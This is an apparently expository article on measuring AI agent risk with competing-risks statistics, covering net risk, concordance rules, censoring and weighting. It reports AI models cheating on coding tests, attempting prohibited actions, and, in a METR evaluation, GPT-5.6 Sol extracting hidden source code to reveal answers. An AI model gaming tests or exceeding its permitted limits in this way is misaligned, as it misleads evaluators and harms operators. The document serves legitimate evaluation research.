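Now suppose that A's 9.8% and B's 0.9% are the chances of finishing the task at each step, rather than of breaking down. The cumulative incidences are still 2.0% and 6.3%, but they now reflect much better on A. A does harm once for every 49 tasks it finishes, and B once for every 9. A is safer for an operator with a fixed list of tasks, because its speed prevents harm and the work still gets done.

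If the operator uses the time saved to give A more tasks, A is more likely than B to do harm over the same running time, even though its risk per task is lower. Over 100 steps of continuous work, A has an 18.1% chance of doing harm and B has a 9.5% chance, but A finishes about ten tasks in that time and B about one. Speed should count in a system's favour if the amount of work is fixed, but not if the running time is fixed.

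Young and colleagues make a related distinction between welcome and unwelcome competing events. A doctor or patient may not mind if a treatment reduces hospital-acquired infections only because patients go home sooner, but they will certainly mind if it reduces deaths from prostate cancer only because more patients die of heart disease first. A finished task is more like a welcome competing event, and a crash is more like an unwelcome one.

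They also argue that it makes little sense to imagine a hospital that never discharges anyone, including patients who have recovered. Almost no recovered patients stay in hospital, so there would be almost no data on those who do. The same problem arises for an agent that has delivered its report and has nothing left to do. An evaluator can avoid it by removing only the breakdowns and keeping the finished tasks. If half of A's harmless endings were finished tasks and half were breakdowns, removing the breakdowns would raise its risk to 3.9%. Removing the finished tasks as well would raise it to 18.1%. An evaluator who reports a net risk therefore has to specify which endings were removed.

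Refusals and safe stops deserve credit too, at least when stopping was right. In Bouke's model, a run on a task that the agent cannot complete within its permitted limits can end only in harm, a safe stop, or termination by a monitor. With no monitor and an unlimited budget, the risk of harm is *e*/(*e* + *g*), where *g* is the chance of a safe stop at each step. If *g* is zero, harm is certain eventually, however small *e* is. Bouke cites a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict their specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. When GPT-5 could flag such a task for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. A ranking that removed safe stops would leave out much of that improvement if it came from GPT-5 stopping more often. Bouke cautions that the option may also have made GPT-5 less inclined to try cheating.

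A system that refuses every task at its first step has zero cumulative incidence of harm, so it would rank first on that measure. Publishing the completion rate next to the harm rate makes such a system easy to spot.

### The objection to net risk

The main complaint about net risk is that it describes a system nobody has built. *Competing risks and the clinical community* calls this setting a "virtual world" and points out that the answer depends on how the competing event disappears. "Survival without lung cancer", for example, has at least two values. If a new chemotherapy abolished deaths from lung cancer, death rates from other diseases would stay much the same, but if everyone gave up smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall as well.

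Breakdowns can also disappear in several ways. A developer might give A more memory, add software that corrects its malformed commands, or replace the underlying model with a more careful one. More memory might leave the harm rate at 0.2%, in which case 18.1% would be right. The added software might raise the harm rate by correcting a deletion command that would otherwise have failed. A more careful model might lower it.

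Other statisticians have raised more general objections. In *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models*, Andersen and Keiding argue that some quantities are well defined mathematically but not equally meaningful in practice, and propose three principles for checking them. *Multistate models as a framework for estimand specification in clinical trials* (2022) criticizes causal claims about trials that do not reflect the actual trial or patient care. According to *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, the usual calculation of net risk from the cause-specific hazard gives a probability only if the competing events are independent after accounting for known characteristics. It may not be possible to check this independence from logs alone.

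The objection is weaker for software than for patients, because a developer can often fix a crash and rerun the tests, whereas nobody can run a trial in which cancer patients cannot die of anything else. If the repair is specific and feasible, net risk is a prediction that the developer can test on the repaired system. The objection remains strong when the competing event is finishing the task, because no sensible repair would stop an agent from finishing.

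### Comparing two systems when one breaks down more

Researchers in causal inference have proposed several ways to compare two treatments that also affect a competing event. In their terms, switching from B to A is a treatment, and its effect is the difference in the risk of harm between the two.

The total effect is the difference in cumulative incidence with every competing event left in place. For A compared with B, it is 2.0% minus 6.3%, or about −4.3 percentage points. Estimating it requires the weakest assumptions. If the evaluator assigns tasks to the systems at random and no log is cut short, Young and colleagues' results imply that counting harmful runs is enough to estimate it.

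But the total effect does not explain why one system does less harm. Young and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a drug immediately kills every patient through heart disease, and so appears to protect them all from prostate cancer. They suggest also reporting the effect on the competing event, which would expose the problem. By step 100, about 98% of A's runs have broken down, compared with 57% of B's. Combining harm and breakdowns into a single outcome would make A look worse (nearly 100% against 63%), but almost all of those outcomes would be breakdowns, and the evaluator asked about harm.

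The direct effect is the difference in net risk, 18.1% minus 9.5%, or 8.6 points in the other direction. Breakdowns can't explain this difference, because the comparison removes them. Young and colleagues list three assumptions behind the comparison. Among runs with the same recorded history, those that break down must have been as likely as the others to do harm if they had continued. Some runs with each kind of history must avoid breaking down, and the imagined removal of breakdowns must be well defined.

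In *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019) imagine splitting a treatment into two components, one that affects the event of interest and one that affects the competing event, and then changing one component at a time. This avoids removing either event. An example in *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) shows the motive. Two scientists know how a drug changes both deaths and kidney events but still disagree about how it causes the change in kidney events.

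For agents, the components might be the language model and the software that runs its tools. Suppose that A's harm rate comes entirely from its model and its breakdown rate entirely from its software, and likewise for B. Combining each model with each set of software gives these risks by step 100:

| | A's software (9.8% breakdowns) | B's software (0.9% breakdowns) |
|---|---|---|
| A's model (0.2% harm) | 2.00% | 12.17% |
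| B's model (0.1% harm) | 1.01% | 6.34% |

Replacing B's model with A's while keeping B's software adds 5.83 points, a separable direct effect. Then replacing B's software with A's subtracts 10.17 points, a separable indirect effect. The total effect is their sum, −4.34 points. A's model is more dangerous than B's in either system's software, but by only 0.99 points in A's.

This calculation assumes that, among runs with the same measured characteristics, changing the software doesn't affect the model's harm rate and changing the model doesn't affect the breakdown rate. The assumption fails if an unmeasured factor, such as the difficulty of the task, causes both harm and breakdowns. Stensrud and colleagues point out that a trial with all four combinations of software and model could test it. Such a trial is often impossible in medicine, but an evaluator with access to both systems may be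 able to build the two missing combinations in an afternoon and count the harmful runs directly.

The effects of some systems are harder to separate. Statins seem to reduce both dementia and deaths from heart disease by lowering cholesterol. To separate the two effects, Stensrud and colleagues had to imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. Similarly, an agent may both crash and delete files because it writes careless commands, in which case no software change would remove only the crashes. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the definition of separable effects to more cases, but these effects can be interpreted as direct and indirect only under further conditions.

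The choice of comparison can affect the conclusions drawn from real data. Both groups analysed a trial of estrogen therapy for prostate cancer, with 125 patients on a high dose and 127 on placebo. Stensrud and colleagues estimated a three-year risk of death from prostate cancer of 14% on estrogen and 21% on placebo. They estimated 15% for an imagined drug with estrogen's effect on the cancer but no effect on other deaths, so only one of the seven percentage points came from patients dying of something else first. Young and colleagues estimated that over five years estrogen reduced the risk by 6 or 7 points in total, but by only 1 to 3 points if other deaths were eliminated. The analyses do not contradict each other, because the horizons differ and the confidence intervals are wide, but someone who read only one would form a different idea of how the drug works from someone who read only the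 other.

Another proposal, the survivor average causal effect, compares treatments only among people who would avoid the competing event under either one. For A and B, this group would be the runs that wouldn't break down with either system. Stensrud and colleagues object that nobody can identify who is in this group, because no patient can take both treatments at once. An evaluator can give both systems the same task, but A may still crash on one attempt and not the next by chance, so running each system once doesn't show which runs belong to the group.

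Harm ends a run, so a run that does harm cannot break down later. Of 1,000 runs of A, only about 20 avoid a breakdown by step 100, almost all because they do harm first. About 429 of B's runs avoid a breakdown, including 63 that do harm. If the two systems' breakdowns are unrelated, the risk of harm in the group where neither breaks down is nearly 100% for A and 15% for B. These numbers mostly reflect how the group was chosen. A more useful comparison would use tasks where repeated runs show that neither system ever breaks down. It assumes that enough such tasks exist, and its results apply only to those tasks, which are probably easier than the rest.

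### Attempts and successes

A system may also have a low harm rate because its environment blocks its harmful actions. Bouke divides the per-step harm rate into two factors, *e* = *a* × *b*. The attempt rate *a* is the probability that an agent still running tries something outside its permitted limits at a given step, whatever its intentions. The success rate *b* is the probability that the environment lets the attempt take effect.

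Suppose A attempts a forbidden act at 0.4% of steps, and half of these attempts succeed in its environment. B attempts one at 1% of steps, but its environment blocks nine out of ten. The harm rates are the same as before, 0.2% for A and 0.1% for B. If B moved to A's environment and behaved the same way, its harm rate would rise to 0.5%, more than twice A's. An evaluator who wants to rank the systems rather than their test environments would therefore compare attempt rates.

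Models can attempt prohibited actions far more often than they complete them. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted such actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and completed them in 3. The studies used different tasks, so they do not show which model is worse, but a ranking by completed harm would favour the second model, even though it attempted prohibited actions more often. Both studies report shares of runs rather than attempts, and a run can include several attempts. If an environment lets one attempt in five succeed, harm will occur in about half of the runs with three attempts.

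We can't learn anything about the agent from a harm rate of zero if the environment blocks every harmful attempt. Bouke makes this point about an experiment in which the test software blocked the prohibited tools and recorded no unauthorized tool calls in 840 runs. The attempt rate would still distinguish a system that never tries from one that tries constantly. Bouke proposes that developers publish each model's attempt rate, measured in an environment that fixes the success rate by design.

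The attempt rate can change even when the model doesn't, though. Bouke warns that it depends on the tools available, the feedback the agent receives and whether earlier attempts failed. It also depends on the instructions. In one study, the forbidden tools always worked, so every attempt succeeded. Restoring the original limits on the agent's authority reduced the rate of harm from 62% to zero. A fair ranking by attempts needs the same tools, instructions and responses to the agent's actions for every system.

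The success rate can also depend on the agent, because a more skilful agent may choose attempts that are more likely to work. Two agents with equal attempt rates would tie in a ranking by attempts, even if one kept repeating a blocked action while the other looked for one that would succeed. Running both in the same environment and recording successes as well as attempts would show the difference. For an operator who has already chosen the environment, the product *e* is still the rate that matters, since blocked attempts do no damage there.

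## How should runs that ended in another way be counted?

An evaluator who compares runs in pairs also has to decide how to count runs that ended in something other than harm. If A's run broke down at step 6 and B's caused harm at step 40, the evaluator could count B's run as worse, or leave the pair out because A's run had already ended by step 40. Statisticians have defined a concordance index for each choice, and the two indexes rank systems A and B in opposite orders.

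### Never harmed, or not comparable

Wolbers and colleagues describe both definitions. Under the one they adopt, a run that ends in a competing event counts as never harmed. They give every such run a harm time of infinity, which places it after all the harmful runs no matter when it ended. The concordance index is then

C = P(run 1 has the higher score | run 1 did harm, and run 2 did harm later or ended in another way).

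The alternative compares a harmful run only with runs that had not yet ended when the harm occurred:

C* = P(run 1 has the higher score | run 1 did harm, and run 2 was still going after that step).

We'll call these the never-harmed rule and the still-running rule. With a horizon of 100 steps, they treat pairs as follows.

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Never-harmed rule | Still-running rule |
|---|---|---|---|
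| Harm at step 40 | Harm at step 60 | Run 1 is worse | Run 1 is worse |
| Harm at step 40 | Breakdown at step 60 | Run 1 is worse | Run 1 is worse |
| Harm at step 40 | Reaches step 100 | Run 1 is worse | Run 1 is worse |
| Harm at step 40 | Breakdown at step 6 | Run 1 is worse | Not comparable |
| Breakdown at step 40 | Breakdown at step 6 | Not comparable | Not comparable |

The rules disagree only about the fourth row, where the other run had already ended harmlessly before the harm occurred.

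Wolbers and colleagues justify each definition by imagining a treatment. If the treatment prevents only deaths from heart disease, it will not help a patient who is about to die of cancer, so a good score should rank that patient below one who will die of heart disease. This supports the never-harmed rule. But if the treatment also affects cancer, the patient who dies of cancer first might have benefited too, and it is unclear which of the two needed it more. This supports the still-running rule, which leaves such pairs out.

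A filter that blocks an AI agent's deletion commands is like the treatment that affects only heart disease. It makes no difference to a run that will crash at step 6 before trying to delete anything. Replacing the agent's model with a more careful one is like the broader treatment, because it may prevent both the crash and the deletion.

The definitions also depend on different quantities. Under the never-harmed rule, the probability that run 1 does harm first at step *k* is the probability that it does harm at that step, multiplied by the probability that run 2 has not done harm by then. Both probabilities can be calculated from the cumulative incidence of harm. Breakdowns lower that incidence, but once we know it, it makes no difference whether the harmless runs crashed at step 3 or finished their task at step 99.

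Under the still-running rule, the second number is the probability that run 2 has not ended in any way by step *k*. Calculating it also requires the cumulative incidence of the competing events. Wolbers and colleagues therefore think the rule is less suitable for judging predictions of one event's absolute risk, but that it could help to assess a model that predicts both events together.

Ahuja and van der Schaar (2018), in *Joint Concordance Index*, call the never-harmed definition the most commonly used one for competing risks. They object that it doesn't test whether a model predicts which event will happen. They propose an index that counts a pair as correct only if the model also predicted how the first run would end. This could suit a hospital planning for several diseases, but it would work badly for rare harm. Of every 100 endings of system A, 98 are breakdowns, so the index would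 mostly measure how well a model predicts breakdowns.

### Coding a breakdown as censored

Evaluators can adopt the still-running rule by accident. Ordinary survival software accepts only two outcomes, event or censored, so an evaluator whose logs contain harm, breakdowns and unfinished runs may enter both the breakdowns and the unfinished runs as censored. *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often do this with medical data.

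The ordinary concordance index compares two runs only if the one with the shorter recorded time ended in harm. Suppose the evaluator has coded all breakdowns as censored, and run 1 did harm at step 40. If run 2 broke down at step 60, the pair counts. If run 2 broke down at step 6, the software drops the pair, because without the breakdown run 2 might have done harm at step 20 or never. The still-running rule compares the same pairs.

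Ties are the one exception. When one run does harm at step 12 and another breaks down at the same step, most software counts the pair, because it treats the second run as having outlasted the first. The still-running rule, as written above, excludes the pair.

This coding treats a run's ending as unknown even though it is known, and the resulting error depends on how common the competing events are. Sierra and colleagues chose data sets for their benchmark in which roughly 10% or more of the patients had a competing event, a threshold suggested by Austin and colleagues. By step 100, 98% of A's runs and 57% of B's have broken down.

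Some models also learn from still-running pairs during training. *The Loss or the Architecture?* (Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis, 2026) gives the ranking part of the training objective for DeepHit, the neural network whose concordance depended heavily on the software package. This part compares each patient who had an event only with patients who had neither dropped out nor had any event by that time. A developer could therefore train a model on one rule and grade it on the other. This may not matter much in practice, since neither the training objective nor the type of network measurably changed the concordance index in the paper's benchmark.

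The software documentation may not make the choice obvious. According to *Evaluating discriminatory ability of prediction models for competing risks outcomes* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the concordance function in the R package pec keeps people with competing events in the comparison, as the never-harmed rule requires. This works only if the evaluator has recorded breakdowns as a separate type of event.

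### The two rules applied to A and B

Suppose an evaluator draws 100,000 random pairs, each with one run of A and one run of B, and records which run did harm first within 100 steps. In about two of these pairs, both runs do harm at the same step, and we leave those pairs out.

| | A did harm first | B did harm first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-harmed rule | 1,982 pairs | 6,229 pairs | B riskier in 76% |
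| Still-running rule | 1,817 pairs | 826 pairs | A riskier in 69% |

For the never-harmed rule, let *f*(*k*) be the probability that a run does harm at step *k*, and *F*(*k*) the cumulative incidence by that step. Adding up over steps 1 to 100,

P(A first) = Σ *f*_A(*k*) [1 − *F*_B(*k*)] = 0.0198,

P(B first) = Σ *f*_B(*k*) [1 − *F*_A(*k*)] = 0.0623.

B's share is 0.0623/(0.0198 + 0.0623), or 76%. Because harm is rare, almost every comparable pair contains only one harmful run, so B's share is close to what the cumulative incidences alone would give. These are 2.0% for A and 6.3% for B, which also give 6.3/(2.0 + 6.3), or 76%.

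For the still-running rule, both runs must have reached step *k*, which has probability 0.9^(*k*−1) × 0.99^(*k*−1), or 0.891^(*k*−1). Then one must do harm while the other continues:

P(A first) = Σ 0.891^(*k*−1) × 0.002 × 0.99 = 0.0182,

P(B first) = Σ 0.891^(*k*−1) × 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0083.

The first factor is the same in both sums, so the ratio is 0.00198 to 0.0009 at every step, and A's share is 69% at any horizon. This is close to the 67% that A would get from the per-step harm rates alone, which are 2 to 1. The ordinary index also gives 67% when breakdowns are coded as censored. The two-point difference comes from leaving out pairs in which one run broke down at the same step where the other did harm.

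The reversal comes from pairs in which one run had already broken down when the other did harm. In about 5,400 of these pairs, B did harm after A broke down, but in only about 165 did A do harm after B broke down. The never-harmed rule counts all of these pairs, and the still-running rule counts none. With a horizon of 10 steps, fewer runs have broken down, and both rules rank A as riskier. Under the never-harmed rule, A counts as riskier in 58% of comparable pairs.

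An operator who will abandon broken runs should therefore use the never-harmed rule, which ranks the systems by how many runs end in harm. The still-running rule better suits a regulator comparing systems at equal exposure, but it isn't a reliable substitute for the net risk. In the A and B example, the two agree only because A's per-step harm rate is higher than B's at every step.

Suppose instead that A has a 0.2% chance of harm at each of the first 10 steps and 0.05% after that, while B stays at 0.1%. A still has a 10% total chance of ending at each step. B now has both the higher net risk by step 100 (9.5% against 6.3%) and the higher cumulative incidence (6.3% against 1.5%). But the still-running rule ranks A as riskier in 63% of comparable pairs, because most of A's runs break down early, so most comparisons come from its dangerous first steps. If A's developers reduced its breakdowns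 until it had a 1% chance of ending at each step, A's share would fall to 45%, even though its harm rates hadn't changed. Wolbers and colleagues set the definition aside because of this dependence on the competing event.

An evaluator can also count runs that finished their task as never causing harm, since the agent had nothing left to do, and leave out pairs in which a breakdown came first. If half of each system's harmless endings were finished tasks and half were breakdowns, this mixed rule would make B riskier in 65% of comparable pairs. That is close to what we would expect from the risks with only the breakdowns removed, 3.9% for A and 7.7% for B. This rule requires logs that distinguish a finished task from a crash.

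### Deleting the runs that broke down

Some evaluators delete the broken runs and analyse the rest. This can distort the comparison, even though a run that crashed at step 4 hardly tested the agent's behaviour. Among the runs that remain after 100 steps, 99.9% of A's contain harm, compared with 14.8% of B's. A does harm first in 98% of the comparable pairs drawn from these runs.

A's figure is so high because deleting the runs that break down removes almost all of A's harmless runs and none of its harmful ones. A run ends when it does harm, so it can't break down afterwards, and the evaluator keeps every harmful run. A harmless run stays in the data only if it gets through all 100 steps without breaking down. About 39% of B's harmless runs do, compared with about one in 37,000 of A's. Out of 1,000 runs of A, the evaluator keeps the 20 harmful ones and almost certainly no others.

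The percentage therefore depends heavily on how often a system breaks down and can make a safer system look worse. Suppose system C has a 0.05% chance of harm and a 9.95% chance of breakdown at each step. Its per-step harm rate is half of B's, its net risk by step 100 is 4.9% against B's 9.5%, and its cumulative incidence is 0.5% against B's 6.3%. But after the evaluator deletes the broken runs, 99.5% of C's remaining runs contain harm, so C looks almost seven times as dangerous as B.

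Repeating a crashed run until one doesn't crash has the same effect as deleting it, if each attempt starts with a full budget and the evaluator records only the last one. Test software that retries failures automatically may drop data this way without anyone deciding to. The resulting percentage does describe the risk for an operator who also restarts A until a run either causes harm or finishes without crashing. This would take about 50 attempts per task, and 99.9% of the tasks would end in harm. An operator who allows 100 steps in total, including restarts, has only an 18.1% risk of harm.

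Deleting failed runs does not bias the results if the failures are unrelated to the system or the task and happen before the runs start. If a power cut prevents a random tenth of the runs from starting, the other nine tenths still represent the whole. But a power cut at step 50 can only remove runs that have lasted until then. Runs that ended in harm earlier stay in the data, so the remaining runs overstate the rate of harm.

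### Who counts as harmless in the AUC

The AUC at a fixed horizon compares harmful runs with a control group of harmless ones, and the evaluator has to decide whether to include broken runs in that group. Fitzgerald describes a broad control group of all runs that had not done harm by the horizon, however they ended, and a narrow one of only the runs that were still going at the horizon.

With the broad group, the AUC corresponds to the never-harmed rule. Among pairs of one run from A and one from B in which exactly one did harm by step 100, the harmful run is B's in 77%. With the narrow group, the harmful run is A's in more than 99.9% of pairs. Concordance under the still-running rule gives only 69%, because the other run must still be going when the harm occurs, whereas the AUC requires it to still be going at step 100. Choosing the narrow control group therefore has the same effect as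 deleting the broken runs.

The R package timeROC reports both versions of the AUC. In Fitzgerald's simulated data with 500 cases, the same predictions have an AUC of 0.817 with the broad group and 0.831 with the narrow one.

Wolbers and colleagues found a larger difference in real data. They studied 4,144 women aged 55 to 90 from the Rotterdam Study, none of whom had coronary heart disease at the start. Over ten years, 389 had a coronary event and 921 died without having had one. The researchers fitted their models to two thirds of the women and tested them on the other 1,381, of whom 140 had a coronary event.

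| Score | AUC, narrow control group | AUC, broad control group | Concordance, never-harmed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 72.3% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| Age and other risk factors | 79.4% | 72.4% | 71.6% |

The other risk factors were blood pressure and its treatment, diabetes, cholesterol and smoking. Only 41 women in the cohort left observation early without an event, so missing data can't explain much of the eight-point difference for age. Wolbers and colleagues attribute it to age being a strong predictor of both coronary events and other deaths. Women who had a coronary event tended to be older than women who survived to the end of the study without one, so age distinguishes these two groups fairly well. But women who died of other causes also tended to be old, so counting them as controls adds many women with high scores and no coronary event.

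We can estimate how well age separates the two kinds of event. The broad AUC is an average of the AUC against women with neither event and the AUC against women who died of something else, weighted by the size of each group. If the test group had the same mix of outcomes as the full cohort, about a quarter of the broad control group had died. The AUC against those women must then be about 40% for the average to be 64.3%, so age alone usually gave the higher score to the woman who died of something else. By the same calculation, the model with all the risk factors has an AUC of about 51% against those women, so it was hardly better than chance at telling a future coronary patient from a woman who would die of another cause.

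A doctor predicting who will have a coronary event within ten years needs the broad control group, because nobody knows at the start which women will die of something else. The lower figure is therefore the relevant one.

For AI agents, a score may predict both breakdowns and harm, or only breakdowns. Suppose every run has a 0.1% chance of harm at each step. Half the runs are fragile, with a 9.9% chance of breaking down at each step, and half are sturdy, with a 0.9% chance. A score that ranks fragile runs as riskier has an AUC of 0.57 for harm by step 100 with the narrow control group, which consists almost entirely of sturdy runs. With the broad group, its AUC is 0.31, which is below chance, because sturdy runs last longer and so do harm more often.

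The difference follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. With the broad group, the best score ranks runs by their true risk of harm. With the narrow group, it ranks them by their risk of harm divided by their chance of still running at the horizon. A high breakdown rate lowers that chance and so raises the ratio. An evaluator who uses the narrow group may therefore prefer a score that detects runs likely to break down over one that gives the correct risk of harm.

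Wolbers and colleagues illustrate the opposite effect for their own definition. For high concordance, a marker should be strongly associated with the event of interest and only weakly, or even inversely, associated with the competing event. This might frustrate someone looking for early signs of dangerous intent in an agent, because a sign that also predicts crashes would have low concordance. They could instead compare per-step harm rates between runs with and without the sign. But if the aim is to predict which runs will end in harm, the low concordance is correct, since many of the flagged runs will crash first.

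### Cheating runs in METR's time horizon

In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a result that changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on the counting rule (METR, 2026). METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

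GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

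| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The outcome here is success rather than harm, but the problem is similar. Once the model has cheated, nobody can see whether it would have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure is like the never-harmed rule, because it measures how often the model succeeds legitimately when it is free to cheat. How often the model would succeed if cheating were impossible is a question about net risk, and answering it requires knowing how the cheating runs would have gone without cheating.

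Discarding these runs answers that question only if the model would have done as well on them as on similar runs where it didn't cheat. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes tasks it would have failed and makes the time horizon too long. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the test suite take 16 hours or more.

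The choice also affects the model's rank. The Decoder compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier METR evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure, and far above 16 hours under either other treatment. The comparison is weak evidence about which model is more capable, because the confidence intervals are wide and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

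METR did not consider any of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems. METR's later update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

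## When can a run that was cut short be treated as missing data?

The rules for counting pairs all depend on how each run ended, which the evaluator doesn't know for a censored run. The usual solution is to treat the rest of that run as missing and represent it with similar runs that continued. This works only if the interrupted runs would have gone on in the same way as the runs that represent them.

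### The assumption of independent censoring

Suppose observation of a run stops at step *s*. Let *T* be the step at which the run would have ended and *D* the way it would have ended. Let *X* be what the evaluator has recorded about the run, such as the system and the task. Independent censoring means that for every later step *t*,

P(*T* ≤ *t*, *D* = harm | observation stopped at *s*, *X*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*, *D* = harm | run had not ended by *s*, *X*),

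and likewise for each competing event. In other words, once we know *X*, learning that observation stopped tells us nothing more about how the run would have gone on.

*On the assumption of independent right censoring* (Overgaard and Hansen, 2019) calls the version without *X* non-prognostic censoring. Its example is a population register that loses track of people who emigrate. The assumption requires that people who emigrate at 40, say, have the same later risk of each cause of death as everyone else alive at 40. It fails if healthier people emigrate more often.

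A weaker condition is enough to estimate the cumulative incidence from the start of a run. At each step, the rate of each kind of ending must be the same among the runs still under observation as among all runs that have not yet ended. This can be true by luck, for example if the runs lost at step 10 are riskier than average and those lost at step 20 are safer, so that the errors cancel. But predicting the rest of a run that has already reached step 30 requires the stronger condition.

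Neither condition can be tested using only the times and types of the observed endings. Overgaard and Hansen prove that any such data are compatible with the stronger assumption, even when that assumption is false. Testing the conditions requires other evidence, such as a record of why each run stopped or an experiment that resumes some of the stopped runs.

### Weighting the runs that continue

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 runs with a horizon of 100 steps, and no run has a competing event. Five runs do harm by step 50. To save money, the evaluator then stops 500 of the other 995 runs, chosen at random. Of the 495 that continue, five do harm by step 100.

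If the evaluator counts the stopped runs as harmless, the estimated risk is 10 in 1,000, or 1.0%, which is too low because some of those runs would have done harm later. Discarding them gives 10 in 500, or 2.0%, which is too high because it keeps all five early harmful runs but only half of the others.

The solution is to weight each run that continues by 995/495, or 2.01, because it represents itself and about one stopped run. The five later harmful runs then count as 10.05, and adding the five early ones gives 15.05 in 1,000, or 1.5%. Statisticians call this inverse probability of censoring weighting because the weight is one divided by the probability of staying under observation. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, a standard method for estimating cumulative incidence from censored data, gives the same answer here.

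Suppose the evaluator stopped the 500 riskiest runs instead, and 25 of them would have done harm. The true risk would be 35 in 1,000, or 3.5%, but the logs would be the same as before, so the weighted estimate would still be 1.5%. If the evaluator had stopped the 500 safest runs, and none of them would have done harm, the true risk would be 1.0% and the weighted estimate would be too high. Without an assumption about the stopped runs, the evaluator can conclude from the logs only that the risk is between 1.0% and 51%.

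The evaluator can correct for risk-based stopping if the records show what the stopping decisions were based on. Suppose a monitor had flagged 500 of the 995 runs by step 50, and the evaluator stopped 450 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, choosing at random within each group.

| | Runs at step 50 | Runs that continued | Later harmful runs | Weight | Weighted harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
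| Flagged | 500 | 50 | 3 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Unflagged | 495 | 445 | 2 | 1.11 | 2.2 |

With the five early harmful runs, the total is 37.2 in 1,000, or 3.7%. A single weight for all runs would again have given 1.5%. The 3.7% estimate is better, but it depends heavily on three flagged runs. If only two of them had done harm, it would have been 2.7%.

If the evaluator had stopped all 500 flagged runs, no weight could have recovered their risk, because no flagged run would have been left to represent them. Some runs of every kind must therefore stay under observation up to the horizon. Wolbers and colleagues write this condition as

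*G*(τ | *x*) > ε > 0 for every *x*,

where *G*(τ | *x*) is the probability that censoring has not occurred by the horizon τ for a case with characteristics *x*, and ε is some fixed positive number. They recommend calculating these probabilities at several possible horizons before choosing one. An evaluator who has lost every run on hard tasks by step 60 could set the horizon at 60, or rank the systems only on the remaining tasks.

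### Weights for pairs

In the concordance index, each pair gets a weight. Suppose again that the evaluator stops runs at random at step 50, so that each run still going has a 495/995 chance of staying under observation. If run 1 does harm at step 70 while run 2 is still going, we can compare them only because neither was stopped at step 50. Each run contributes a factor of 995/495, or about 2.01, so the pair's weight is 2.01 × 2.01, or about 4.04. If run 2 instead broke down at step 30, the pair's weight under the never-harmed rule is 2.01, because run 2 had already ended before the stop and only run 1 could have been cut short.

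Wolbers and colleagues tested these weights in simulations. A single marker raised the hazards of both the event of interest and a competing event that was twice as common. The horizon was the time by which three quarters of the cases would have ended if none had been censored, and the true concordance up to that time was 62.1%. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 subjects each, with censoring unrelated to the marker. Coverage is the share of 95% bootstrap confidence intervals that contained the true value.

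| Censored before the horizon | Unweighted error | Unweighted coverage | Weighted error | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +1.4 points | 88.9% | 0.0 points | 95.1% |
| 50% | +3.8 points | 59.6% | 0.0 points | 95.3% |
| 75% | +7.9 points | 23.2% | +1.0 points | 81.9% |

The percentages in the first column are shares of the subjects whose observation ended before the horizon, for any reason.

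The unweighted index is too high because censoring removes more late events than early ones, and early events are easier to rank in this simulation. Under the model, concordance is about 76% for the very first events. The marker is less useful for ranking later events because subjects with high marker values tend to leave early, through either event.

The weights are less reliable when 75% of subjects are censored. The weighted estimates varied between data sets with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, but the formula for their standard error averaged only 4.8, so intervals based on it were too narrow. In data sets of 250 subjects, weighting reduced the average error from 8.1 to 2.6 points, but the root mean squared error, which also includes random variation, was about 10 points with or without weights. Rare harm would make this worse, because each data set of 1,000 subjects had about 250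 events of interest before censoring, whereas 1,000 runs of system A have about 20.

Wolbers and colleagues also simulated censoring that depended on the marker, which calls for weights that take the marker into account. With 1,000 subjects and half censored, these marker-based weights had an average error of −0.1 points, compared with −0.5 for simple weights that ignored the marker. With 75% censored, the average errors were −1.8 points for the marker-based weights and −0.4 for the simple ones. The marker-based weighting probably gave a few subjects very large weights, so an evaluator should check the largest weights before trusting the result.

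Weighting also relies on a correct model of when observation stops. Breum and Martinussen propose estimators for a single type of event. These estimators combine a model of censoring with a model of the event, and don't require the censoring model to be correct. They still assume that censoring is independent given the recorded markers, so they can't help an evaluator who stopped the riskiest runs without recording why.

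Censoring can affect the risk score itself as well as its grade. Breum and Martinussen point out that if a Cox model doesn't fit the data, its estimated coefficients depend on the pattern of censoring. Two developers could therefore train the same kind of predictor on the same agents and get different scores because one stopped long runs earlier.

### Whether the stop belongs to the system

Whether a stop is censoring or a competing event depends on which system the evaluator wants to rank. A stop is a competing event if it would also happen when the system is in use, and censoring if it happens only because of the test.

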